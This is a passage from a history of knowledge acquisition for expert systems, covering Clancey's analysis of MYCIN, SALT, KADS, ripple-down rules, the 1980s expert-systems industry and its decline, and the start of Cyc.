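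Her fieldwork is good evidence of how those engineers worked, but it could not show whether other methods would have produced better systems. Two earlier cases support her argument. McDermott's interviews with configuration experts had not revealed how assembly plants handled incomplete orders, and MYCIN's builders gave little thought to how a busy doctor would find time for a consultation. The Nottingham experiment with people who knew nothing about a subject also shows how easily plausible assumptions can be mistaken for expertise.

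However, R1 succeeded despite this omission, which its builders corrected once the program was in use. A project can therefore recover some of the practical knowledge that the first interviews missed, but only if it continues for years rather than ending with a prototype.

Many knowledge engineers shared parts of Forsythe's criticism. In 1989 Buchanan wrote an article with her on the pitfalls of knowledge acquisition. In 1988, *First generation expert systems* criticised builders for overvaluing textbooks and experts' accounts of how they solved problems. It described acquisition as creating a model of the expert's reasoning, an idea that the European KADS project was turning into a method. *Pragmatic considerations for effective knowledge acquisition* (Poulymenakou, Cornford and Whitley, 1990) argued that existing techniques covered too narrow a range of issues for use in organisations.

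Engineers also had a practical reason to rely on interviews. Recording people at work and analysing the results takes a lot of time, and even short think-aloud sessions were the least efficient technique in the Nottingham experiments. An engineer with a few weeks and one willing expert might reasonably choose interviews, even if he agreed with Forsythe about what they would miss.

### Whether acquisition was the main obstacle

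D'Agapeyeff disputed the claim that elicitation was usually difficult. His company, Expertech, sold tools for building expert systems on personal computers, and he drew on its experience with about 2,000 knowledge bases. He thought that experts were very seldom inarticulate or quickly bored, and that a willing expert, with enough prompting, would wear out any knowledge engineer. The exceptions were experts whose managers had ordered them to take part, and he thought such projects would probably fail.

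Expertech's engineers, like McDermott at Digital, relied on the program's mistakes to prompt the expert. D'Agapeyeff noticed that an unfamiliar combination of facts could lead an expert to state a rule, apparently without thinking, that involved factors the engineer had never heard of. In another trial, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing rules for diagnosing four routine conditions and agreed on drafts. The approach could also produce large systems, such as one with about 3,000 rules, divided among 25 linked knowledge bases, that advised a Finnish bank's branches on loans to farmers.

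D'Agapeyeff admitted that his evidence was mainly anecdotal, and he had tools to sell. The doctors' drafts were far from complete. D'Agapeyeff also advised companies to begin with problems that were not too big or complex, and several of his examples explain regulations, for which the law already supplied much of the content. In a 1987 lecture quoted in Shadbolt's 1989 survey, Alan Bundy described the typical British success as a system with fewer than 100 rules for finding faults in one piece of equipment, and he was surprised by how many commercially interesting problems were this simple. Elicitation could well have been routine for such problems.

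In 1988 Cullen and Bryman published *The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck*, a survey of expert system applications. They questioned the standard view that acquisition was the major constraint on development and that the main difficulty in acquisition was matching techniques to types of knowledge, and found that the reality was more complicated. Their survey is broader evidence than one company's experience, but it probably missed projects that people abandoned early, or never started, because the knowledge was too hard to get.

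D'Agapeyeff disputed that experts are hard to draw out, but his own account also limits what his experience can prove. He writes that experts produce a lot of know-how but not in a tidy order, and that making it complete enough for a particular purpose and refining it for users are separate and substantial tasks. Much of the labour on R1 had likewise come after the experts had started talking.

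## From collecting rules to modelling tasks, 1983–2000

The critics of the 1980s thought knowledge engineers failed to obtain much of what experts knew. William Clancey tried to teach from MYCIN's rules and found that engineers could also lose knowledge they had already obtained when they wrote it down as rules. His finding helped lead many researchers to see a knowledge engineer as someone who builds a model of a task, in which the expert's rules are only one part.

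### Teaching from MYCIN's rules

Clancey wrote GUIDON, a program to tutor medical students using MYCIN's knowledge base. MYCIN could already explain its advice by displaying the rules it had used, but Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that these explanations did surprisingly little for students, although the rules came from physicians. A student needs to know why a rule is correct and why a doctor would consider one possibility before another, and MYCIN had no record of either.

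RULE535 shows what was missing. It concludes that the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2) may be causing an infection if five conditions hold:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of the conditions matters in MYCIN, though not in logic, because the program tries to establish each condition in turn before going on to the next. Conditions 1 and 3 therefore make it determine whether the patient has meningitis, then whether the infection is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria. This order follows a sensible strategy of working from the general to the specific, but no rule states that strategy.

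Condition 4 prevents an unnecessary question. If conditions 4 and 5 were swapped, the rule would support the same conclusions, but MYCIN would ask whether six-year-old patients were alcoholics. Only condition 5 is evidence about the cause of the infection, and the rule omits the medical argument behind it. Alcoholics may breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria to the lungs, and they have less resistance to infection.

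MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order in which people had entered them, so the order of some of its questions had no meaning. In one consultation it asked about surgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol, a sequence that no doctor had chosen. A student could not tell which parts of a consultation reflected medical strategy and which reflected only the order in which rules were entered.

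Clancey had been puzzled by such rules for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls an essay he wrote in April 1975, three months after joining the project, on why a rule about tetracycline was so difficult to understand. The rule prohibits prescribing this antibiotic to young children. The drug collects in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, but a program that has only the rule cannot.

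Clancey argued that rewriting the rules to follow the course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms, would not always work. Doctors cannot observe many of the steps, and they often infer how an organism got in only after they have identified it. He thought a causal model was useful for learning a rule or checking a diagnosis, but too slow for ordinary cases. Physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, which suggests that they did not reason through the causes each time.

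A justification could also be useful even if it was wrong. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking that bacteria eat glucose. Biologists had since discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember the rule. By 1993, Clancey regarded a rule's justification as an explanation that people construct afterwards. It helps later readers understand why somebody wrote the rule and how to improve it, but it does not prove the rule correct.

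### Seven kinds of knowledge in one notation

The rest of the MYCIN group had reached a similar view of the rules by 1984. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists seven kinds of knowledge that a program cannot tell apart if it stores them all as uniform rules:

| Kind of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Chance association | At one hospital, *E. coli* has infected a higher proportion of left-handed people than of right-handed people |
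| Statistical correlation | Outbreaks of one form of meningitis tend to occur in crowded living conditions |
| Rule of thumb from experience | Giving drugs by mouth is less reliable in children than injecting them |
| Cause | Streptomycin can cause deafness |
| Definition | All *E. coli* are gram-negative rods |
| Structure | The mouth connects to the pharynx |
| Classification | Viral meningitis is a kind of infection |

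These differences matter for maintenance because a maintainer who sees only if-then statements has to work out which of them need checking. The pattern among left-handed patients might disappear from next year's records, and another hospital should ignore it, whereas the connection between the mouth and the pharynx will not change.

MYCIN performed well without these distinctions, as the group pointed out. But because a vague rule might still give the right advice, the meanings of terms could drift unnoticed. For example, "significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and evidence that a laboratory sample was free of contamination.

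Clancey and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept strategy separate from medical facts. One of its strategic rules, which mentions no specific disease, is to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the causes labelled "unusual" and considers those. The rule about common causes comes first, and the program records that this order is deliberate.

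Separating the knowledge took many hours of consulting the people who wrote the original rules, so the project had to repeat some of its elicitation. Clancey also warned that the new approach could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", which might require a lot of patience and help.

### Heuristic classification

Clancey (1985), in *Heuristic Classification*, looked for common patterns in about a dozen expert systems, most of them built with rules. The systems covered subjects as different as lung disease, drilling for oil and choosing wine, but they reasoned in similar ways. A case of low white blood cells in MYCIN shows the pattern:

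1. **Abstraction.** The patient's white cell count is below 2.5 thousand, which is low. The patient therefore has leukopenia, a shortage of white cells, and so has a weakened immune system. Doctors call such a patient a compromised host.
2. **Heuristic match.** Compromised hosts tend to get infections from gram-negative bacteria.
3. **Refinement.** *E. coli* is one of these bacteria, so it may be the cause.

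Clancey called this method heuristic classification. The abstractions are close to definitions and rarely fail. The match is less certain, because it links a category of patients to a category of diseases without the causal steps between them. These shortcuts make the method fast, and they depend more on an expert's experience than its other parts do.

Programs outside medicine used the same method. GRUNDY, which recommended books, might infer from a reader's dislike of television that the reader was an educated person. It then matched educated people with books about intelligent characters and chose a particular title. Each of these programs selected its answer from a predefined list, whereas DENDRAL and R1 had to construct molecules and computer layouts that were on no list.

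Clancey thought existing descriptions of expert systems were not much help to someone starting a new one. "Rule-based" describes a notation, and "diagnosis" covers tasks that may need different knowledge. An engineer who knows that a task suits heuristic classification also knows what to collect: the observations, the categories they fall into, the possible answers, and the links between the categories.

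The analysis could also expose design mistakes. GRUNDY stored a liking for fast plots as a characteristic of readers, although fast plots are a characteristic of books. One aim of the program was to learn better descriptions of readers, but Clancey pointed out that it should also have been learning better descriptions of books, and that mixing the two could hinder both.

Clancey (1993) writes in *Notes on "Heuristic Classification"* that knowledge engineers had once seen themselves as priests, who received the Word from experts, added nothing and passed it down in written rules. On the new view, an engineer adds a great deal by deciding what type of task the expert performs, how to divide it up and what each piece of knowledge is for. Experts can help to correct the resulting model, even if none of them had ever thought about their work in that form.

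### How SALT chose its questions

A problem-solving method describes how to do a type of task and what role each piece of knowledge plays in it. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) reviews a group of programs that used such methods to interview experts. One of these was SALT, by Sandra Marcus, who worked with McDermott. Its main product was VT (for "vertical transportation"), an expert system that designed elevators.

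Marcus, Stout and McDermott (1988) report that the Westinghouse Elevator Company was using VT, a system for designing elevators. Where possible, VT postponed each decision until it had all the information that affected it, the approach that had let R1 avoid nearly all search. But this was often impossible in elevator design because some decisions depend on each other. VT therefore used a method called propose-and-revise, in which it made a reasonable guess, checked it and corrected it.

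This example is invented and much simpler than a real elevator. The car and its passengers weigh 2,200 kg. Each cable weighs 60 kg and can carry at most 600 kg, including its share of the cables' weight. The total weight determines how many cables are needed, but each added cable increases the total weight.

1. **Propose.** The program ignores the weight of the cables and divides 2,200 by 600, which gives 3.7, so it proposes four cables. It also proposes the smallest available motor, which can lift 2,450 kg.
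2. **Check.** With four cables, the total weight is 2,440 kg, or 610 kg per cable. This is over the limit.
3. **Revise.** The expert's remedy for overloaded cables is to add one. The total is now 2,500 kg, or 500 kg per cable.
4. **Check again.** The cables are now strong enough, but the total is too much for the motor.
5. **Revise again.** The remedy for an overloaded motor is to choose the next larger one, which can lift 3,000 kg. Everything is now within its limits.

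The method uses three types of knowledge: procedures for proposing values, constraints on those values, and fixes for violated constraints. SALT organised its questions around these types. Experts filled in forms for the procedures and constraints, and SALT then prompted them to enter fixes for each constraint. An expert who entered the 600 kg limit would therefore have to say what to do if a design exceeded it. SALT also checked for gaps and contradictions, prompted the expert to resolve them, and turned the answers into a program in OPS5, the language of the later versions of R1.

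Fixes can conflict. Suppose the expert's fix for an overloaded motor were to remove a cable. In the example, this would bring the total back to 2,440 kg and overload the four remaining cables. The program would then add a cable, overload the motor again, and never finish. Each fix is reasonable alone, so an expert who considered them one at a time might not notice the conflict. Marcus and colleagues explain that SALT analysed VT's knowledge base to assess whether its revisions were likely to lead to a solution.

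Other tools asked different questions because they used different methods. Birmingham and Klinker compare six of them, including these four:

| Tool | Problem-solving method | What the tool asks for | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOLE | Suggest explanations for symptoms, then find facts that tell them apart | Symptoms, explanations and distinguishing facts | Faults in car engines and a steel-rolling mill; inefficiencies in a coal-burning power plant |
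| SALT | Propose values, check them and revise them | Procedures, constraints and fixes | Designing elevators; scheduling an engineering department |
| BURN | Find a similar past case and adjust its solution | Past cases, a measure of similarity and ways to adjust a solution | Estimating how much computer hardware a customer needs |
| OPAL | Follow a standard plan and adapt it to the case | Actions, their order and adjustments | Treating cancer patients |

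These tools could help when experts left things out, as Digital's experts had. A tool that requires a fix for each constraint can keep prompting the expert until it gets one, but it cannot prompt for a constraint the expert never mentions.

Birmingham and Klinker also make clear that the tools were useful only at a late stage. Somebody had to analyse the task first and decide which method suited it, and a programmer had to build each method into a tool. If an engineer chose SALT for what was really a diagnostic task, its questions would make little sense to the expert. The tools saved work when several projects could use the same one.

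### Generic tasks, KADS and Protégé

B. Chandrasekaran's group at Ohio State University proposed a set of smaller building blocks called generic tasks, such as assigning a case to a category or choosing and refining a plan. Each task has its own form of knowledge and way of reasoning, and a large problem may need several. For example, a program for houseplants might classify the problem and then plan a treatment. Tom Bylander and Chandrasekaran presented generic tasks as the "right" level of abstraction for knowledge acquisition in a paper in the *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986).

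The group also argued that the best way to write down a piece of knowledge depends on what a program will do with it. At the 1980 workshop on chemical spills, for example, three teams encoded the connection between oil and a sheen on water in three different ways. If the group is right, an engineer who has already chosen a method knows what form the knowledge should take, but she may have to rewrite it before she can use it for another task.

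Researchers at the University of Amsterdam, led by Bob Wielinga and Joost Breuker, turned modelling into a complete procedure for running a project. Their method, KADS, came out of a European research programme and took about 75 person-years to develop. An engineer using it describes the expertise in separate layers before anyone writes the program:

- The domain layer contains facts about the subject, such as that wet soil deprives roots of air.
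- The inference layer describes the types of reasoning step, such as matching an observation to a possible cause, without mentioning plants.
- The task layer specifies the goals and the order of the steps.

KADS also provided a library of models for common tasks, so an engineer could start from a general model of diagnosis and ask the expert for whatever it lacked. CommonKADS, its successor in the 1990s, added models of the organisation, the people and programs involved, and how they communicate. These covered some of the workplace knowledge that Forsythe thought engineers left out.

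The drawback was that experts had to discuss a description on paper for some time before they saw a program make the kind of mistake that had jogged the memories of Digital's experts. KADS did not rule out early prototypes, but a project that built one only after completing the model could not use its mistakes to prompt experts earlier.

Mark Musen at Stanford wanted to make knowledge acquisition tools easier to build. He had worked on OPAL, in which cancer specialists entered treatment plans through forms and diagrams that used their own terms. OPAL suited the specialists because its builders had designed it around cancer treatment, which also made it useless for anything else. Musen's next program, Protégé, let an engineer describe a medical field and then generated a tool like OPAL for it.

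The first Protégé still relied on one problem-solving method. Protégé-II let developers choose among methods and combine them with an ontology, an explicit description of the types of thing in a field and how they are related. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) lists it among the systems with web-based ontology editors.

### The workshops and the Sisyphus problems

Researchers presented most of this work at a series of workshops that John Boose and Brian Gaines started in 1986. They planned the first one, in Banff, Canada, for about 40 specialists. According to Gaines, they received some 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend.

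The *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* contains 42 papers. They cover SALT, MOLE and generic tasks, as well as interviews, card sorts, rule induction, uncertainty and the training of knowledge engineers. The participants included Clancey, McDermott, Michalski and Quinlan, who had previously worked on quite separate approaches.

Similar meetings followed in Europe and the Pacific region. By 2000 there had been 30 of them, with over 1,000 papers. Gaines, in *Knowledge Acquisition*, counts the 2011 conference as the fiftieth. Knowledge acquisition had become an academic speciality, studied for its own sake and not only to get rules for a particular program.

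With so many methods, researchers needed a way to compare them. From around 1990 the workshop community set common problems under the name Sisyphus. The first was to assign the members of a research group to offices. The head needed a central office, for example, and smokers could not share with non-smokers. Teams that read the same short description produced very different models. Some treated the problem as a search for an arrangement that satisfied constraints, and others as a form of classification.

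This variety counts against the idea that an engineer simply uncovers a model already in the expert's head. It also made the solutions hard to compare, because each group filled the gaps in the description in its own way. The organisers therefore made the second problem, Sisyphus II, much more detailed. It used VT's elevator task and came with a long specification and a formal description of the parts and constraints. Teams using Protégé-II, CommonKADS and several other approaches modelled the same elevators.

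The elevator problem gave some evidence that reuse was possible. Musen's group took the propose-and-revise method it had used for elevators and used it to work out the shape of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. The method proposes positions for pieces of a molecule and revises them when they conflict with laboratory measurements. Later researchers tried the reverse, reusing VT's knowledge about elevators with a different problem solver.

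In both directions, somebody had to translate between the method's terms and the subject's. A general method refers to parameters, constraints and fixes, and an engineer has to decide which facts about ribosomes belong in each category. This may take less work than starting again, but the Sisyphus groups did not measure their effort in a way that would show the difference.

The elevator problem also left out most of knowledge acquisition. Marcus and her colleagues had already obtained the knowledge from Westinghouse's engineers, and the participants received it in writing. The organisers tried to correct this with a third problem, about identifying igneous rocks. They released interview transcripts and other raw material in stages and asked participants to record their effort, but few groups took part. Sisyphus therefore tested how well different approaches could represent and reuse knowledge,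 but did little to test whether they made knowledge easier to acquire.

### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton, an Australian researcher, rejected the assumption that a project should begin with a model. He had helped maintain an earlier expert system that interpreted thyroid tests, and had found that experts' explanations changed from case to case. He concluded that an expert who is asked for a rule justifies her conclusion to a particular person, by pointing out how the case differs from the alternatives under discussion, rather than reporting how she reached it.

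Compton's method, ripple-down rules, stores each justification together with the circumstances in which the expert gave it. Suppose a grower starts with a plant that has yellow leaves, wet soil and no webbing. She gives the program one rule:

- **Rule 1.** If the leaves are yellow, the plant has had too much water.

The next plant has yellow leaves, dry soil and webbing. Rule 1 applies, but the grower says the problem is spider mites. The program compares this plant with the one that led to Rule 1 and lists the differences, which are the dry soil and the webbing. She chooses the webbing, and the program attaches an exception to Rule 1:

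- **Rule 2.** If Rule 1 applies but there is webbing, the plant has spider mites.

A third plant has wet soil and no webbing, and only its lowest leaves are yellow. Rule 1 applies and Rule 2 does not, so the program again suggests too much water. The grower says that the plant is healthy and is just losing its oldest leaves. She selects the position of the yellow leaves from the list of differences:

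- **Rule 3.** If Rule 1 applies and Rule 2 does not, but only the lowest leaves are yellow, the plant is healthy.

The program still diagnoses the first plant correctly, because each new rule includes a condition that plant did not meet. The grower does not need to know how the program is organised or look through the other rules. Unlike in R1, an exception can override only the rule it is attached to.

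This protection has a drawback. A fourth plant has webbing but green leaves. Rule 1 does not apply, so the program never reaches Rule 2 and gives no diagnosis. The grower has to add a new rule, outside Rule 1, that links webbing to mites again. A modeller would have recorded once that mites make webbing and used that fact wherever it was relevant.

The method had a serious test in PEIRS, a system that added interpretive comments to a hospital laboratory's chemical pathology reports. Over nine months of operation, it acquired more than 950 rules covering thyroid tests, arterial blood gases and several other test groups. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his routine work and needed no programming skills. *Ripple down rules* describes building such a system as a minor daily task of correcting wrong interpretations.

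PEIRS gained roughly five rules a day over nine months, or about 195 working days, as fast as R1 had grown in the summer of 1979. This comparison somewhat overstates how much knowledge PEIRS gained, because many ripple-down rules are small exceptions and some repeat knowledge already elsewhere in the system. But PEIRS grew without a knowledge engineer, which the MYCIN group had once hoped to achieve.

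The repetition became a problem when a report needed more than one comment, because the original method gave each case a single conclusion. If three comments could each apply independently, the pathologist might need rules for all seven combinations. This limited how far PEIRS could extend to other common tests, and Compton's group later developed a version that allowed several conclusions per case.

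The conditions for PEIRS were also unusually good. New cases arrived every day, already described by measurements in the laboratory's computer, so nobody had to invent the attributes as Quinlan had done for chess. A pathologist could recognise a bad comment as soon as he read it. Elevator design is harder to correct this way, because one unsuitable part can affect many others and the expert may have to revise several decisions together.

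Other evidence suggests that exceptions are a natural way to express some kinds of knowledge even without a stream of cases. Gaines cites a 1991 experiment in which Rob Kremer encoded an oil company's procedure manual and found that rules with exceptions suited it best. A ripple-down knowledge base is less suitable for teaching, because its structure depends partly on the order in which mistakes came up. A student reading it would face the same difficulty that Clancey's students had with MYCIN.

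## The expert systems business and its decline, 1980–1995

While researchers were still looking for better ways to acquire knowledge, companies were paying for shells and knowledge engineers. Around 1980, Feigenbaum was getting several phone calls a week from businesses that wanted to send staff to his laboratory, commission a project or obtain software. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Feigenbaum and his colleagues responded by founding two companies, IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) and Teknowledge. Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group soon joined them as leading suppliers of shells, training and consulting.

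Many of the larger shells were written in LISP, and big LISP programs ran slowly on a shared mainframe. Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., both founded in 1980, sold single-user computers designed for the language.

The business grew quickly. *Business Week* estimated in 1984 that there were forty artificial intelligence companies, and General Motors paid $3 million for just over a tenth of Teknowledge. American universities produced only 25 to 30 PhDs in the field each year, so an engineer who had built a couple of systems could expect a salary of $70,000 to $90,000. About 800 people went to the American association's first conference in 1980, and more than 3,000 went in 1984, two-thirds of them from outside academia. In 1985 the international conference in Los Angeles drew over 7,500. Gaines remembers thousands of people trying to get into theatres with 500 seats or fewer.

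He also reproduces a forecast from that year that put sales of expert systems at $74 million in 1985 and $810 million in 1990, when the whole artificial intelligence industry would be worth $4.2 billion. But INPUT (1985), a market research firm, expected people to overrate expert systems and then undervalue them, as they had done with earlier computer technologies.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

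Governments added to the excitement. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, half-billion-dollar programme to develop computers for artificial intelligence. Its engineers planned machines in which many processors would draw logical inferences at the same time.

Britain responded with the Alvey programme. In the United States, computer and chip manufacturers paid for a joint research company called MCC, which recruited Lenat from Stanford in 1984. The Defense Department launched Strategic Computing, which was meant to produce self-guided tanks, automatic copilots for fighter aircraft and expert systems for naval warfare.

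Feigenbaum later played down Japan's part in the American military programme. At a 2018 industry meeting, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), he said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had supported artificial intelligence since the 1960s and used the Japanese project as an excuse to ask for more money. Some of the money helped move expert systems research into military projects, where large defence contractors had to learn the technology from the researchers.

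The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s. It had built working parallel computers, but they found almost no commercial use.

### Which tasks suited the technology

Bobrow and two colleagues at Xerox reviewed what it had taken to build three expert systems they considered successful: XCON; the Dipmeter Advisor, an oil exploration program; and Xerox's own Pride, which helped engineers design the paper-handling parts of copiers.

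The knowledge Pride needed was spread among many engineers. Some could produce a plausible design but could not analyse whether it would work, and others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. Before writing any code, the team put the knowledge into a document of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices. The experts corrected it, and the knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following it to the letter. This exposed steps the experts took without mentioning them. R1's mistakes had exposed similar omissions, but that had required a working program.

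The Dipmeter Advisor interpreted measurements of how rock layers tilt around a borehole. Schlumberger, an oil services company, began studying the idea in 1978 and had a prototype in 1980, but the program was so slow that the company rebuilt it for a different computer by 1983. The user interface made up 42 per cent of the finished program, compared with 30 per cent for the knowledge base and inference engine together. The team discovered late in the project that its expert worked in a very different style from other specialists.

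Bobrow and colleagues concluded that a small demonstration might take a few months, but a large system ready for use took years and tens of person-years. They recommended choosing tasks that met several conditions:

- An expert needs an hour or two to do the task. A shorter task probably doesn't justify the effort, and a longer one probably needs too much knowledge.
- The task comes up often enough to provide test cases.
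- It needs little common sense, understanding of English or complicated reasoning about space and time.
- Experts are available for much of the project and want it to succeed.
- The solution is valuable enough to pay for years of work.

Even a task well suited to an expert system could disappear before the system was finished. Xerox spent three months on a prototype called Darn, for repairing a troublesome computer disk unit, and then had to interrupt the project for three months. Meanwhile, it replaced the disk with one that technicians could fix by swapping a single circuit board, so nobody needed Darn's knowledge any more.

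These guidelines came from a few projects, two of them at the reviewers' own company, and Pride was not yet in regular use. But the guidelines give a realistic idea of what a customer took on when it bought a shell. According to Bobrow and colleagues, projects sometimes ended abruptly when the excitement of the prototype wore off and managers worked out what it would cost to finish and maintain the system.

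### What became of the early systems

The best evidence on what happened to finished systems is Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), a follow-up survey that traced, by telephone, a subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third of these were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them.

Gill found that technical or economic failure did not explain most of these short lives. The most important reasons appeared to be managerial:

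- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The project had trouble moving from development to maintenance.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

This is evidence against the idea that expert systems died out because engineers could not get enough knowledge out of experts. These systems already contained the knowledge they needed, and mostly did what their owners wanted. But two of the four reasons concern maintenance, which is part of knowledge acquisition. When the developers left, a company could lose the only people who understood why the rules were written as they were.

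Like Cullen and Bryman's survey, Gill's probably missed projects that ended early because the knowledge was too hard to get.

### Why the vendors declined

The suppliers' troubles began before most of Gill's follow-up period was over. Several went out of business in 1987 and 1988. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), the newsletter editor Paul Harmon estimated how much American vendors had earned from their tools, in millions of dollars:

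| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools for personal computers and workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 |
| LISP-based tools | 20 | 22.5 |
| Tools for one type of problem | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 67.5 | 80.5 |

Harmon warned that no single number was reliable, and elsewhere in the same issue he put mid-sized tools in 1989 at about $30 million. Consulting brought his 1989 total to about $105 million, compared with the $570 million forecast in 1985 for that year. The forecast may have counted more than American tool vendors, and the research firm Ovum's estimate was about twice Harmon's, but even $210 million would have seriously disappointed investors.

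Judging by the table, expensive LISP machines were only part of the problem. They hurt the companies that depended on them, since few businesses wanted a separate computer for one kind of program. But VP-Expert, a shell for ordinary personal computers, cost only $249 and had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools. If the price of hardware had been the main obstacle, small tools like this should have prospered, yet total income from them fell by about 40 per cent in a year. British companies had mostly avoided expensive hardware from the start. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that personal computer shells dominated the British market, but the systems in use there were few and relatively simple.

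Connecting expert systems to a company's other software was a more general difficulty. Butler Cox (1987) still listed integration with mainstream data processing as a future development. Feigenbaum recalled trying to sell IntelliCorp's software to the department that ran Shell's main computers. Its manager had struggled to get approval for much more ordinary software and thought adding LISP was crazy. Research groups had been happy to experiment, but the people responsible for a company's daily operations had little to gain from taking a risk. Mainframe sales doubled in 1989, which shows that customers did want integration once they could buy it. Harmon was so encouraged that he declared the "AI winter" over. The market faded anyway, so poor integration can't have been the only cause.

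Some founders blamed the companies' managers. IntelliCorp had five chief executives, and Feigenbaum said the new industry had attracted only second- and third-tier managers. The historian Thomas Haigh pointed out that database companies also had academic founders and venture capital, and that somebody was bound to make a fortune from databases. Bad management can explain why a particular company failed, but not why no competitor took its place.

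Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes the 1980s boom as a government-funded bubble. Brad Allen of Inference told the meeting that government money had given his company a distorted idea of the market. Inference was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began selling its shell, but the buyers were early adopters. Once they had finished experimenting, they decided that the software was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Feigenbaum denied that funding collapsed when Japan stopped looking like a threat. The two accounts are compatible, because public money could have inflated the first wave of sales even if the funding did not later collapse.

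### How much the bottleneck explains

Feigenbaum's own answer at the meeting came from the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in Japan, an enthusiast for artificial intelligence. In 1987 Feigenbaum had asked him what to tell Americans about Fujitsu's experience with expert systems, and he replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

Harmon disagreed because he thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems, and he noted that companies had not started asking for them in the thirty years since. Lenat and Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp did not accept this. Lenat thought the tools were too complicated. Customers who bought Inference's shell usually began by turning off its advanced features because they didn't understand them, and what remained was too limited to be worth the cost.

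The participants were explaining their own industry's failure three decades later, so their memories are weak evidence. But Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at Schlumberger, made an argument that does not depend on memory. He said that most of the work in building a system was getting the knowledge, and that the vendors' tools did little to help with it. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum agreed.

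An expert system shell was a poor product to sell in large numbers, even if it worked perfectly, because the buyer had to begin by finding an expert and a knowledge engineer and setting aside several years. A company that bought a database program, by comparison, usually had its customer and stock records already and needed only to transfer them.

The results could be impressive when the vendor also supplied the labour. Teknowledge built a system for General Motors' finance company that examined car dealers' books for fraud or mismanagement, because the two specialists who could do this were unable to keep up. Shortly before the system was ready for testing, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the finance company $8 million. The developers ran the unfinished program on the dealer's earlier books, and it found the problem in records from well before the bankruptcy. But according to Denny Brown, who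 ran such projects at Teknowledge, they needed people with master's degrees in artificial intelligence from Stanford. The need to hire such people limited how fast the business could grow.

Later events offer a partial test of Harmon's view. In the 2000s banks and government agencies spent heavily on "business rules", which are company policies and procedures written as if-then statements for an inference engine to apply. Harmon reported that the suppliers were old expert system vendors, and that this knowledge was very easy to capture because it was already written in rulebooks. So there was a market for inference engines when the knowledge was easy to capture. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the bottleneck, because companies may simply have wanted to enforce procedures more than they wanted to copy an expert's judgement.

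The bottleneck therefore convincingly explains why shells never became a mass product. It is a less convincing explanation for the systems Gill traced, unless the bottleneck includes maintenance. Maintaining XCON cost $2.7 million a year in 1987, according to Feigenbaum.

### Systems that worked and lost their name

Expert systems remained in use after the vendors declined. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes or seconds. This does not contradict Gill's finding that most early systems fell into disuse, because people are more likely to publish successes and a published system may not have lasted. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles.

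Other software companies also built the technique into their products. Feigenbaum remembered that some employees of the database company Oracle attended his all-day tutorial in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided that they could put rules inside Oracle's software and did not need the expert system companies. Neuron Data, which sold one of the leading shells, became Blaze Software and used the same technology for business rules.

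Gaines calls this the "Michie effect", after Donald Michie's observation that people stop regarding a technique as intelligent once they understand how it works. There was also a commercial reason. In 1990 Harmon predicted that companies would soon replace the term "expert systems" with "knowledge-based systems", partly because only a small minority of the programs had ever done an expert's job. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) similarly describes the decline of expert systems as partly a change into a general class of "intelligent systems".

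However, not every program that uses if-then rules is a surviving expert system. A program that applies a bank's written lending policy uses an inference engine, but nobody had to draw the policy out of a specialist. If an expert system must contain knowledge drawn from a specialist, the dealer fraud program was one, but much business-rules software is not. The inference engine was the part of the technology that spread most easily, and it had never been the bottleneck.

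## Cyc and the attempt to encode common sense by hand, 1984 to the present

Companies that sold expert system shells supplied the reasoning software and left each customer to find the knowledge. Douglas Lenat proposed to write down the everyday knowledge that all expert systems lacked, so that it would only have to be done once and any program could use it. He started the project in 1984 at the research company MCC and called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia".

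### The car with measles

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compare an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a cliff at its edge, because the program performs well inside its field and fails completely just outside it. They imagine a program for diagnosing skin diseases that might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. Its rules about measles could all be correct, but it doesn't know that only living things get diseases, a fact no dermatologist would think to mention.

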